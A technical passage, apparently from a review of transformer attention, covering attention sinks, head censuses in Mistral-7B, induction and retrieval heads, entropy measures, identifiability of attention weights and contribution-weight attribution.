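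Query-key normalization limits how much attention can concentrate. With 64 entries of variance 1, queries and keys have length 8, so scores after the usual division lie between −8 and 8. If one key matches the query perfectly and all the others are at right angles to the query, its score is 8 higher than theirs. The matching token then gets 43 percent of the weight among 4,000 tokens but only 2 percent among 128,000. Many models include a learned scale after the normalization, which can raise these limits.

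Score capping replaces each score $s$ with $c\tanh(s/c)$, which leaves small scores almost unchanged and keeps all scores between $-c$ and $c$. A cap of 50 protects training from runaway scores but still allows a spread of almost 100, far more than a head needs to produce nearly one-hot weights at any current context length.

### Telling a needed choice from an accidental one

A concentrated attention pattern is weak evidence that the task required selection, because softmax training can produce one whether or not it did. The evidence is better when the task's structure is known. Maximum retrieval depends on one particular item, but in the four-label task every token has the answer, so a similar heat map there is not evidence of what the task needed.

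For tasks in between, retraining from several random starting points can help show what determines which token wins. The weight should go to different tokens in different runs if the winner depends on small initial differences, as in the theorem, and to the same kind of token each time if the data determine the winner. Agreement between runs isn't conclusive, though, because a causal mask makes the first token visible to every query, and this advantage could make it win in every run even if the task doesn't require its content.

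Another check is to train a matched model with a different attention function. If it does equally well with much flatter weights, the task doesn't require concentrated weights, although the softmax model may still depend on them. If the model with flatter weights does worse, concentration may have been useful, but the different function may also have made training harder.

Training tends to concentrate softmax attention weights, so flat weights can be more informative than concentrated ones. If a head's weights stay flat after long training, on inputs short enough that dispersion isn't the cause, the head may be computing an average that the model needs, like the heads in Merrill and colleagues' small models that attended to every visible token. It may also have received too little training signal to change, so a separate test is needed to show whether the model uses the average.

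## Where trained heads put their weight

In most pretrained language models, the token with the most attention weight is the first one in the text, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across this while trying to run models on endless text. A model stores the key and value vectors of every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. One way to save memory is to keep only the vectors of the most recent tokens. But when Meta's Llama-2-13B read a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, its perplexity reached 5,158. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model equally uncertain, so lower is better.) Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40.

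The opening words of a book are little help in predicting a sentence thousands of tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60, so the model depended on having tokens at the start of the text but not on those particular words. They named such tokens attention sinks. They explain that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant to the current query. The first token is a convenient place because every later query can attend to it.

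Dropping the sink also increases every other weight, because softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the sink held 0.7 of the weight, the others become 3.3 times as large. How much this raises perplexity depends on the model. With 4,096 tokens in memory, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 without any initial tokens, 11.9 with one and 9.6 with four. With 2,048 tokens in memory, removing all the initial tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9.

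### How common sinks are

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their weight, averaged over the queries in a 64-token text. The count covered nearly all heads in two widely used open models:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |
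| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |

The 0.3 threshold is arbitrary, and the percentages tend to fall as texts get longer, especially with a stricter threshold. Short texts also favor the first token, because early queries have few other tokens to attend to. But over 64 tokens, a head with equal weights would give the first token an average weight of only 0.074, far below 0.3, so short texts can't account for most of the effect.

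The last column shows how the first token stands out. Llama and Mistral use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the token vectors. If all the tokens are the same, their vectors stay the same through every layer, and the first token no longer stands out. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, so its first token remains recognizable. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) placed a fixed token at a chosen position throughout pretraining. At position 2, that token drew attention away from the first. When it was placed at about position 16 or later, the first token became the sink again.

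Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the vector passed between layers is much longer for the first token than for other tokens, while the first token's key and value vectors are shorter than average. The key still gets high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as most queries. Because the value vector is short, even a large weight on the first token adds little to the output.

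### A sink as an off switch

If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

$$(1-\alpha_1)\sum_{j>1} \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_1}\,v_j ,$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the sink's weight. The sum is the average that the head would return without the sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) therefore treats $1-\alpha_1$ as a gate, which can also be written as

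$$1-\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_1-\Lambda}}, \qquad \Lambda = \ln\sum_{j>1}e^{s_j} .$$

The gate opens when the other tokens' scores are high enough, taken together, to outweigh the sink's score.

Suppose a start token with a score of 6 and a value vector of (0, 0) comes before "The old dog barked". The start token gets 0.87 of the weight for "barked", and the output shrinks from (1.00, 2.78) to (0.13, 0.36). The weight on "dog" falls from 0.92 to 0.12, but "dog" still gets more weight than any other word, with 92 percent of the weight that isn't on the start token.

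This is the no-op explanation, in which a sink allows a head to return almost nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads, found by other researchers, that fit it well. One, in Gemma 7B, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. The other, in Llama 2-7B, has varied attention patterns on code but attends almost entirely to the first token on Wikipedia text, so a heat map made only from Wikipedia text would not show what this head does on code.

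A second explanation treats the sink as a bias term, a constant that raises the first token's score for every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced where this constant comes from in a model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector to every query. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position's embedding into a vector with a few very large entries, and the key matrices map these entries to a direction that matches the query bias. In layers 4 to 11, queries in the second half of 40-token texts gave the first position 0.563 of their weight on average. The researchers then changed one component at a time:

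| Change | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Zero three randomly chosen columns of the key matrices | 0.563 |
| Zero the three columns that read the large entries | 0.367 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 0.017 |

The sink in GPT-2 therefore comes from position, not from the word. But many models with no query bias or no position embeddings also form sinks, so a different mechanism must produce them.

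A third explanation, from Barbero and colleagues, is that sinks limit mixing. Every attention layer averages information from several tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Putting weight on a token that contributes almost nothing reduces this mixing. This is compatible with the no-op explanation, since a head that does nothing also moves no information between tokens. The bias explanation describes how the first token gets its high score, and the previous section's account of training describes why such a pattern might grow even when equal weights would be enough.

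The first token, which acts as the sink, is not quite empty. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that its value vectors point slightly away from those of the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the others have a similarity of about 0.2 with one another. Shrinking the first token's value vectors towards zero made the model's predictions steadily worse. They interpret this as the sink cancelling some of what the many small weights on ordinary tokens contribute, which would otherwise add up in the direction those tokens share.

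### Models can lose many sink heads

If a head with a strong sink is usually off, removing it should have little effect on the model. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested each model on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Removing a head with a high average weight on the start token almost never changed accuracy. The exceptions were in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where removing heads with fairly strong sinks occasionally lowered accuracy. Removing heads with low start-token weight had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy.

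Removing many sink heads at once does more harm. At a pruning ratio of 25 percent, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests fell from 67.3 to 63.1 percent, and its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6. One set of exam questions is also a narrow test, because a head that is off for nearly every query in it can still matter for the few inputs that activate it, which may be only apostrophes or code. The start token can remain essential even when many of the heads that attend to it are expendable, as the perplexity of 5,158 shows.

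### A task that forces a sink

Ran-Milo proves that for one kind of task a softmax head can't avoid a sink. Each text in the task has a start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens. The trigger and the ordinary tokens carry random content. At the trigger, the head must return the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must return zero.

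The theorem covers a single layer with one head. For any text length and tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta$ such that if a head's worst-case error is at most $\eta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the texts, it gives the start token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its weight at every non-trigger position. The sink therefore has to get stronger as the error gets smaller.

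The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a very accurate head regularly leaves a noticeable share of its weight on tokens with content at positions where it must return zero. Because the contents are random, the tokens' value vectors can't be counted on to cancel out, so they must be nearly zero for a sizeable set of contents. At the trigger, however, the average must include these same tokens. If two short texts differ only in one such token, their correct outputs differ by a fixed amount, but the head returns almost the same vector for both, so it can't be very accurate.

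Ran-Milo notes that the argument needs only two properties of the weights: their sum must stay above some positive constant, and adding a token must never increase another token's weight. Sparsemax and entmax have both properties, so they still need a sink even though they can assign weights of exactly zero. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with 0 and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. It solves the task with no weight on the start token, because it gives every token a weight of zero when there is nothing to return.

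For models with several layers, the theorem is weaker and guarantees a strong sink in at least one layer and at one position. It doesn't cover several heads working together, where its conclusion can fail. For example, two heads with opposite value matrices can both average the tokens with content, so that their outputs cancel. At the trigger only, the second head puts all its weight on the start token, whose value vector is zero, so only the first head's average remains. This pair solves the task without a sink at any of the positions where the theorem requires one. Yet when Ran-Milo trained a two-layer model with two heads per layer on 16-token texts, every head formed a strong sink. A four-layer model that solved the task had at least one head without a sink.

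The model that Varre and colleagues studied in the previous section needed a constant output but could have produced it with equal weights. In the theorem's task, equal weights would give the wrong answer, so the task requires a sink. A language model could contain both kinds of sink, and they would look the same on a heat map.

### Alternatives to the first token

A small change to softmax gives a head somewhere else to put its weight. Adding 1 to the denominator,

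$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}} ,$$

has the same effect as adding a hidden token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The weights on the real tokens can then sum to less than 1. Xiao and colleagues trained three language models with 160 million parameters to compare this with standard softmax and with a learned sink token at the start of every text. The table gives perplexity with a memory of 1,024 tokens:

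| Model | No initial tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 27.9 | 18.5 | 18.1 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The model with the added 1 still relied on its first tokens, and losing them hurt it far more than it hurt the standard model. Part of the reason may be that the hidden token's score is fixed at 0. To give the hidden token 90 percent of the weight when 1,000 visible tokens have equal scores, a head has to lower all their scores to about −9.1. It may be easier to raise the score of one visible token.

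A learned score for the hidden token avoids this difficulty, but it may not be enough either. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports trying such a score, in the style of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The score took most of the sink's weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The final design leaves the score out.

Gated attention lets a head reduce its output after softmax by multiplying that output by learned gate values between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) gives the main results of Qiu and colleagues, who tested this in a 15-billion-parameter model. The first token's average attention weight fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. It fell only to 30.1 percent when all heads shared one gate value, which makes sense if different heads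 need to be off at different times. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-context tasks, compared with 31.7 without gating.

Rizwan and colleagues didn't see the same effect in their models, but these had only about a million parameters. Changing the training objective but not the architecture did remove almost all of the sink, much as in Varre and colleagues' small transformers. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without requiring the weights to add up to a fixed total. On the whole, the evidence from larger models supports the off-switch explanation, because most of the weight on the first token disappears when a head has another way to output little.

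### A census of 1,024 heads

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B put the rest of their weight, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels, with 102,400 queries in all. Oskin sorted each head's weight by how the attended token relates to the query. The categories include the token itself, the previous token, several bands of distance, earlier occurrences of the same word, sentence starts and matching quotation marks.

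Oskin counts sinks separately and defines them broadly. They include the start token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any other token that takes more than 5 percent of all the weight in a passage. Together they hold 59.8 percent of the weight. The last column below converts the published shares, which leave out the sinks, into shares of all weight:

| Where the weight goes | Share of non-sink weight | Share of all weight |
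|---|---|---|
| Sinks | – | 59.8% |
| The query's own token and the 64 before it | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token and their neighbors | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, quotation marks | 5.8% | 2.3% |

Nearby tokens get much more weight than their number alone would explain. A query at position 1,500 can attend to 1,436 tokens after the first 64. If all weights were equal, the nearest 65 would get about 4.5 percent of the non-sink weight, but they get more than half.

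The 59.8 percent covers more than the first token, and it isn't comparable with the 46.7 percent from the gated-attention study. Some tokens in the first 64 positions have content that a later query could use. The 5 percent rule also removes the tokens that attract the most attention, which could include a character's name that many queries look up. Oskin has evidence, though, that weight on the sinks isn't ordinary reading. In the two layers reported, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over the latest 64 tokens harmed predictions more than removing the head.

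Sink use also varies between layers and queries. The sinks receive 84 percent of the weight in layer 2 but only 35 to 39 percent in layers 0 and 13. The median head puts at least 90 percent of its weight on sinks for 3.8 percent of queries, and a quarter of the heads do so for more than 22.6 percent. Most heads are therefore partly off most of the time, but rarely almost completely off.

### What "diffuse" means in the census

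Oskin measured the share of each head's non-sink weight that goes to its largest category. One head was nearly pure, 18 were mixed, and 1,005 were diffuse. In the median head, the largest category receives 23 percent of this weight. The largest category is distant content words in 490 heads and the previous token in 214.

A head that is diffuse in this sense can still have concentrated weights. For example, a head might put all its weight on a single token for every query. That token might be the previous token for a quarter of queries, the latest sentence start for another quarter, and a distant noun or number for the rest. The head's entropy would be zero for every query, but it would look diffuse across the whole census. Conversely, a head that spreads its weight evenly over 500 distant content words is perfectly pure, because all 500 are in one category.

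The classification also depends on how finely the categories divide the text. When Oskin merged them into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local heads. Making distant function words a separate category reduced the number of diffuse heads from 1,005 to 932. Few heads in Mistral-7B performed only one of the listed functions on English novels. Labels such as "the previous-token head" therefore describe a head's most common behavior, which for most heads accounts for less than a quarter of their non-sink weight.

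### Heads that copy

The clearest cases of selection in the census are heads that match the current word to an earlier occurrence of it. If "old dog" appeared earlier and the current token is "old", the model can locate the earlier "old" and predict the word that followed it, "dog". Researchers have studied one form of these heads, called induction heads, since 2021. An induction head attends to the token after the earlier match. It can locate that token because a head in an earlier layer has added information about "old" to the vector at "dog". Mistral's parameters fit this two-step account. Of 248 heads that depend on such information in the keys, 167 have their strongest single source in the first two layers. Those source heads put 49 percent of their weight on the previous token, compared with 1.8 percent for heads in general.

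To find the heads whose copying is useful, Oskin used attention as a prediction rule that goes to the earlier occurrence a group of heads attends to and copies the token that followed it. Oskin then measured how much this rule improved a simple word-based predictor at guessing the model's own top choice. Oskin chose sixteen heads on half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Thirteen heads were chosen both times, all in layers 15 to 22.

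The rule applied at 10 to 20 percent of positions and improved agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Choosing the latest occurrence instead improved agreement by 0.6 to 0.7 points, the best rule based on text alone by just under 1 point, and rules built from heads that attend to the nearest 16 tokens by at most 0.08 points. The gain is small, but the comparison shows that these heads pick better occurrences than simple text matching does.

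Trained heads put more weight on a token that follows a match, especially a longer match. Oskin compares the weight on a token with the same head's average weight at that distance. One head in layer 18 gives 21 times the average to a token that follows a one-word match and 176 times to a token that follows a two-word match. For all heads together, the figures are 1.7 and 3.8. Classic descriptions of induction heads involve a single-token match, so this is a more selective version of the same behavior, in which the weight also depends on the length of the match.

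In about a tenth of the cases where a rule that looks for the longest matching phrase applied, the sixteen heads chosen on each half selected a useful occurrence and the rule did not. In roughly 80 percent of these cases, no word before the selected occurrence matched the words before the query. The heads often selected a passage from the same scene or about the same person, typically around 100 tokens back. Such cases have little overlap by construction, and Oskin didn't measure how common similar passages were among the alternatives, but something other than repeated phrases must be guiding the choice.

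Oskin identifies these heads with the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues described in 2024, which copy relevant facts from long texts. The layers match, since attention to the distant text peaked in layer 15 when a model correctly retrieved a seven-digit code planted far back in a document. But Oskin didn't check whether the same individual heads were responsible. Even in this successful retrieval, the distant tokens got only 6.7 percent of the weight on average and 23.5 percent at the peak. A few heads may have given them much more, but a heat map averaged over heads would make the code look unimportant.

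The copying heads meet the first condition for selection given in the first section, because their weight depends on a match between the query and the text. The evidence that they meet the second condition is indirect. The tokens they attend to help predict the model's output, but Oskin didn't remove any head to see whether the output changed.

### How a sink changes the entropy

A sink can make a head look much more selective than it is. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone measured an average attention entropy of 1.21 on web text. When they left out the first token and rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, the average rose to 2.61.

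Converting these figures into numbers of tokens requires the base of the logarithm, which the paper's formula doesn't specify. Natural logarithms are the default in most software for this kind of work, and a rough calculation also supports that reading. The first token's average weight in this model is 0.708. If every query gave it exactly that weight and had an entropy of 2.61 over the remaining tokens, the total entropy would be 0.60 + 0.292 × 2.61 = 1.37 with natural logarithms, or 0.87 + 0.292 × 2.61 = 1.63 in base 2. The measured 1.21 is closer to 1.37, although the check can't be exact because the first token's weight varies between heads.

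| Base of the logarithm | Effective tokens with the first token | Effective tokens without it |
|---|---|---|
| *e* | 3.4 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.1 |

With natural logarithms, leaving out one token therefore quadruples the effective number. A typical head puts most of its weight on a token with almost no content and spreads the rest over the equivalent of about 14 others, so the first figure alone could wrongly suggest that the head picks three or four tokens.

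Even 13.6 is lower than the ordinary mean would be. Raising *e* to an average entropy gives the geometric mean of the effective numbers, which a few very broad heads raise much less than they raise the ordinary mean. If nine heads each used 10 tokens and a tenth head used 1,000, the geometric mean would be 16 and the ordinary mean 109.

### Counting to 90 percent

Pankov and Harik (2025), in *SUS backprop*, counted how many tokens it takes to cover 90 percent of the attention weight in Mistral-7B and three of Meta's older OPT models. They averaged over 1,000 texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. In most layers, the count was about a tenth of the tokens a query can attend to. The average query in a 2,000-token text can attend to about 1,000 tokens, so around 100 of them cover 90 percent of the weight. The fraction needed was largest in the lowest layers and rose slightly again in the last ones.

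Individual heads differ widely from this average. In a typical layer, most heads need relatively few tokens, and their counts grow more slowly than the text. A few heads need far more, and their counts grow almost in proportion to the text. These few raise the arithmetic mean well above the geometric mean, and the difference widens as the text gets longer. In some heads of the OPT models, the count rises and falls periodically along the text. Mistral-7B, the largest of the four models, had the lowest counts overall.

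A count of 100 tokens and an effective number of 3.4 aren't in conflict. The models and text lengths are different, but the measures also respond differently to the same weights, as three invented heads show:

| How the head divides its weight | Effective tokens | Same, without the sink | 90 percent count | Same, without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.708 on a sink, the rest evenly on 14 tokens | 4.0 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
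| 0.95 on a sink, the rest evenly on 500 tokens | 1.7 | 500 | 1 | 450 |
| 0.7 on a content word, the rest evenly on 10 tokens | 3.7 | 3.7 | 8 | 8 |

Only the third head favors a word with content, although the first and third look almost equally selective by effective tokens alone. The 90 percent count is less sensitive to a moderate sink, but it fails once the sink has 90 percent of the weight, because the count is then 1 however the head divides the rest. The second head is nearly off and favors none of the other 500 tokens, yet it looks very selective by both measures.

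When there is a sink, a 90 percent count also leaves out more than 10 percent of the weight on the other tokens. With 0.708 on the first token, the count reaches 0.9 after including only 0.192 of the remaining 0.292. It therefore leaves out about a third of the weight on tokens with content.

Leaving out the sink also hides how active the head is. In the second head, the 500 tokens together get only 5 percent of the weight, so their even spread may hardly affect the output. It is best to report the sink's weight and the concentration of the remaining weights as two numbers, for each head and not just as a model-wide average.

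Counts like these can rule out some claims. If a head needs 100 tokens to reach 90 percent of its weight, it isn't copying from a single token the way hard attention would. But the counts don't identify the tokens that received the weight or show whether those tokens would keep it in a different text. They also don't show whether a broad head is useful. Pankov and Harik suggest that their broadest heads either average many redundant value vectors or extract nothing useful, and the 90 percent count would be the same in both cases.

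## Why a weight is not a token's contribution to the output

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose value vectors are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0, 1, 0) select the middle token and give an output of 1. Weights of (0.5, 0, 0.5) also give an output of 1, even though the middle token gets no weight. Later layers receive only the output, so switching between these patterns doesn't affect the rest of the network.

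The ambiguity also arises with softmax weights, which are never exactly zero. Any weights of the form $(t, 1-2t, t)$ give an output of 1, including (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). The weights here are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the head's output and value vectors don't determine them uniquely.

### How many patterns give the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is the normal situation for long inputs. Suppose we change the weights for one query by amounts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$. The output and the total weight stay the same if

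$$\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0 .$$

With value vectors of $d_v$ entries, these are $d_v + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, which leaves at least $n - d_v - 1$ free dimensions. BERT, a language model from Google, accepts up to 512 tokens and has value vectors of 64 entries, so a full-length input leaves at least 447 free dimensions for each query. The three-token example has one free dimension, described by the number $t$.

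The new weights must also be non-negative. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed, and infinitely many patterns give the same output. The theorem doesn't bound the size of these steps, however, and concentrated weights may allow only small changes. Suppose there are 512 tokens, and each value vector has 64 independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. One token has a weight of 0.99, and the others share the rest equally. That token's value vector has a length of about 8, while the other vectors have components of at most about 3 in its direction. Any other weights that produce the same output must therefore give this token at least about 0.98. If its weight were 0.5, the same calculation would allow it to fall to about 0.2.

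Trained value vectors aren't independent, and moving weight between tokens whose vectors are nearly identical barely changes the output. But the 447 free dimensions don't imply that a sharply concentrated head could have attended to other tokens and produced the same output. The three-token example allows such a large shift in weight because the middle value vector is the average of the other two.

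For short inputs, however, the output can determine the weights uniquely. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) shows this for a full-rank value matrix and token vectors that are affinely independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to 1. A 64-dimensional space has room for at most 65 such vectors, which agrees with the count above.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call what remains effective attention. It is the coefficient vector with the smallest norm that produces the same output from the same value vectors. For values of 0, 1 and 2 and an output of 1, effective attention is (0, 0.2, 0.4), whichever weights the head used. The coefficients don't have to sum to 1, and some can be negative.

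In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew towards 128. Raw attention peaked in the middle layers on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and in the last layers on punctuation. Effective attention had neither peak, so Brunner and colleagues concluded that the weight in these peaks was irrelevant to the output.

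Effective attention can't show which token a head picked, because it depends only on the output and the value vectors. If the attention weights are (0, 1, 0), effective attention can give the third token twice the coefficient of the second, even though the head gave the third token zero weight.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that coefficients that don't form a probability distribution are hard to interpret. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor their sum. In the three-token example, it turns both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) into (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). They also claim to prove that the result is never negative, but with the same three values, weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) become about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15), which sum to 1 and give the same output of 0.03. In their experiments with non-transformer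 models on four text datasets, replacing the weights with efficient attention changed the predictions by only 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square), as it should when the output stays the same.

### Which alternatives a head can produce

A head can't produce arbitrary weights, because it computes them from queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof by Brunner and colleagues leaves out this restriction. For a text of $n$ tokens, the scores form an $n \times n$ table. If queries and keys have 64 entries, the table has rank at most 64, meaning that every row is a linear combination of the same 64 rows. The scores needed to produce an alternative set of weights are the logarithms of those weights, up to a constant for each query, and the table of these scores may have a higher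 rank.

To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to classify film reviews. For each of a set of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, they built 1,000 alternative weight tables that satisfied all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every alternative needed scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. But the alternatives were random, and random tables nearly always have a high rank, so the experiment doesn't rule out alternatives that the head could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested.

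Counting dimensions gives a rough idea of how much the restriction matters. With value vectors of 64 entries, the weights for all $n$ queries can vary in $n(n-65)$ dimensions without changing the output. Limiting the rank of the scores to 64 should reduce this to about $64(n-65)$. For 128 tokens, that is a drop from 8,064 to 4,032, so many alternatives remain if both queries and keys can change. If the keys are fixed and only one query can change, there are 64 numbers to adjust and 64 output entries to match, which generally rules out a continuous range of alternatives, though isolated ones may exist. If the value vectors were the same as the keys, there would be no alternatives.

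Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to make weights more identifiable by changing the model's design. Shorter keys restrict the possible scores further, and they didn't reduce accuracy on ten text classification tasks. On film reviews, accuracy was 88.4 percent with keys of one entry and 80.3 percent with keys of 64 entries. Value vectors of 512 entries instead of 64 made the weights identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens. These were small models on fairly simple tasks, and one-entry keys would probably harm a language model much more.

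Anyone who can run a model can read its attention weights directly, without inferring them from the output. Identifiability, meaning whether the output determines the weights uniquely, matters because the rest of the model receives a head's output but not its weights. A head can give the middle token 98 percent of its weight even if other weights would have produced the same output. Even when the weights are unique, they don't show how much each token added to the output, because that also depends on the value vectors.

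### The length of the value vector

A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2 to the output, twice as long as the one added by a weight of 1 on a value vector of length 1. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) uses this example to warn against interpreting weights alone.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. It replaced the weight $\alpha_j$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_j \tilde v_j \rVert$, where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the head's part of the output matrix has transformed it. The weighted vector is what the token adds to the layer's output through that head. In a typical head, the lengths of the unweighted vectors $\tilde v_j$ varied by about 22 percent around their mean. In the most variable head, the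 longest was 13 times as long as the shortest.

The more weight separator tokens received, the shorter their vectors tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. Special tokens and punctuation therefore contributed little, although they dominate BERT's heat maps. This agrees with the account of attention sinks as an off switch.

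Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's position in a frequency list had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A heat map of weights therefore doesn't show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words through their value vectors. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the lengths of the weighted vectors also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

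### Contribution weights

The length of a token's weighted vector is not enough to measure its contribution, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel out. Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weights account for this by measuring how far each token's weighted vector extends in the direction of the output.

Let $o = \sum_j \alpha_j \tilde v_j$ be the output for one query. Taking the dot product of both sides with $o$ gives

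$$\lVert o\rVert^2 = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(o \cdot \tilde v_j) .$$

Dividing by $\lVert o \rVert^2$ splits the number 1 into one part per token:

$$c_j = \frac{\alpha_j\,(o\cdot \tilde v_j)}{\lVert o\rVert^2} = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\cdot \cos(o, \tilde v_j) .$$

A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a token's contribution is its weight times its vector's relative length times its vector's alignment with the output. The contribution is negative if the angle between the token's vector and the output is more than 90 degrees.

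In the first section's example, "dog" has a weight of 0.920 and a contribution of 0.986, so the two measures nearly agree. They no longer do in that section's variant, where "old" has the value vector (40, 0) and the output is (2.74, 2.78):

| Token | Weight | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.017 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.003 |
| old | 0.046 | 10.26 | 0.70 | 0.330 |
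| dog | 0.920 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.670 |
| barked | 0.017 | 0.26 | −0.70 | −0.003 |

"Old" supplies a third of the output with less than 5 percent of the weight.

For a layer with several heads, Cunningham and Cirone use the sum of all the heads' outputs as $o$, so the contributions of all tokens in all heads add up to 1. This measure shows when one head's output opposes the others', which a heat map of a single head cannot show. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token had an average weight of 0.708 but accounted for 0.142 of the output by this measure.

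In that model, the weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contributions for tokens after the first. Weight times relative length explained 58 percent, and weight times cosine explained 83 percent. For the first token, the weight alone explained only 8 percent. These figures show that raw weights are a poor substitute for contributions, and that direction accounts for more of the difference than length. They don't show that contributions matter to the model, because contributions are by definition the product of the three factors.

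### Removing the tokens with the highest scores

To find out whether contributions matter to the model, Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens from Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They gave each token a score in each head, averaged over all later queries, and compared four ways of scoring:

- the raw attention weight;
- the weight times the length of the value vector;
- the same product divided by the length of the layer's output;
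- the size of the contribution weight, ignoring its sign.

They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity. If a score reflects importance, zeroing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot and zeroing the bottom ones should raise it very little.

On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best by both criteria in all four models and at every removal rate. Raw weights did worst, and including direction improved the results most. The order was similar on educational web text, except that raw weights behaved differently in DeepSeek-7B when the researchers removed high-scoring tokens. On multiple-choice and reading tasks, the researchers could remove more low-scoring tokens without reducing LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy when they scored the tokens by contribution weight.

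These tests protected sink tokens from removal. Cunningham and Cirone counted a token as a sink if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the start token. When they repeated the tests without this protection, removing the tokens with the highest raw weights made the models collapse immediately, while removing those with the highest contributions did gradual damage. They interpret the collapse as evidence that raw weights wrongly rank sinks as important. But when top-ranked tokens are removed, more harm counts as a better score, so raw weights did better here. The models depend on their sinks, and contribution weights rank them low. The finding that contribution weights are the better guide therefore applies to tokens other than sinks.

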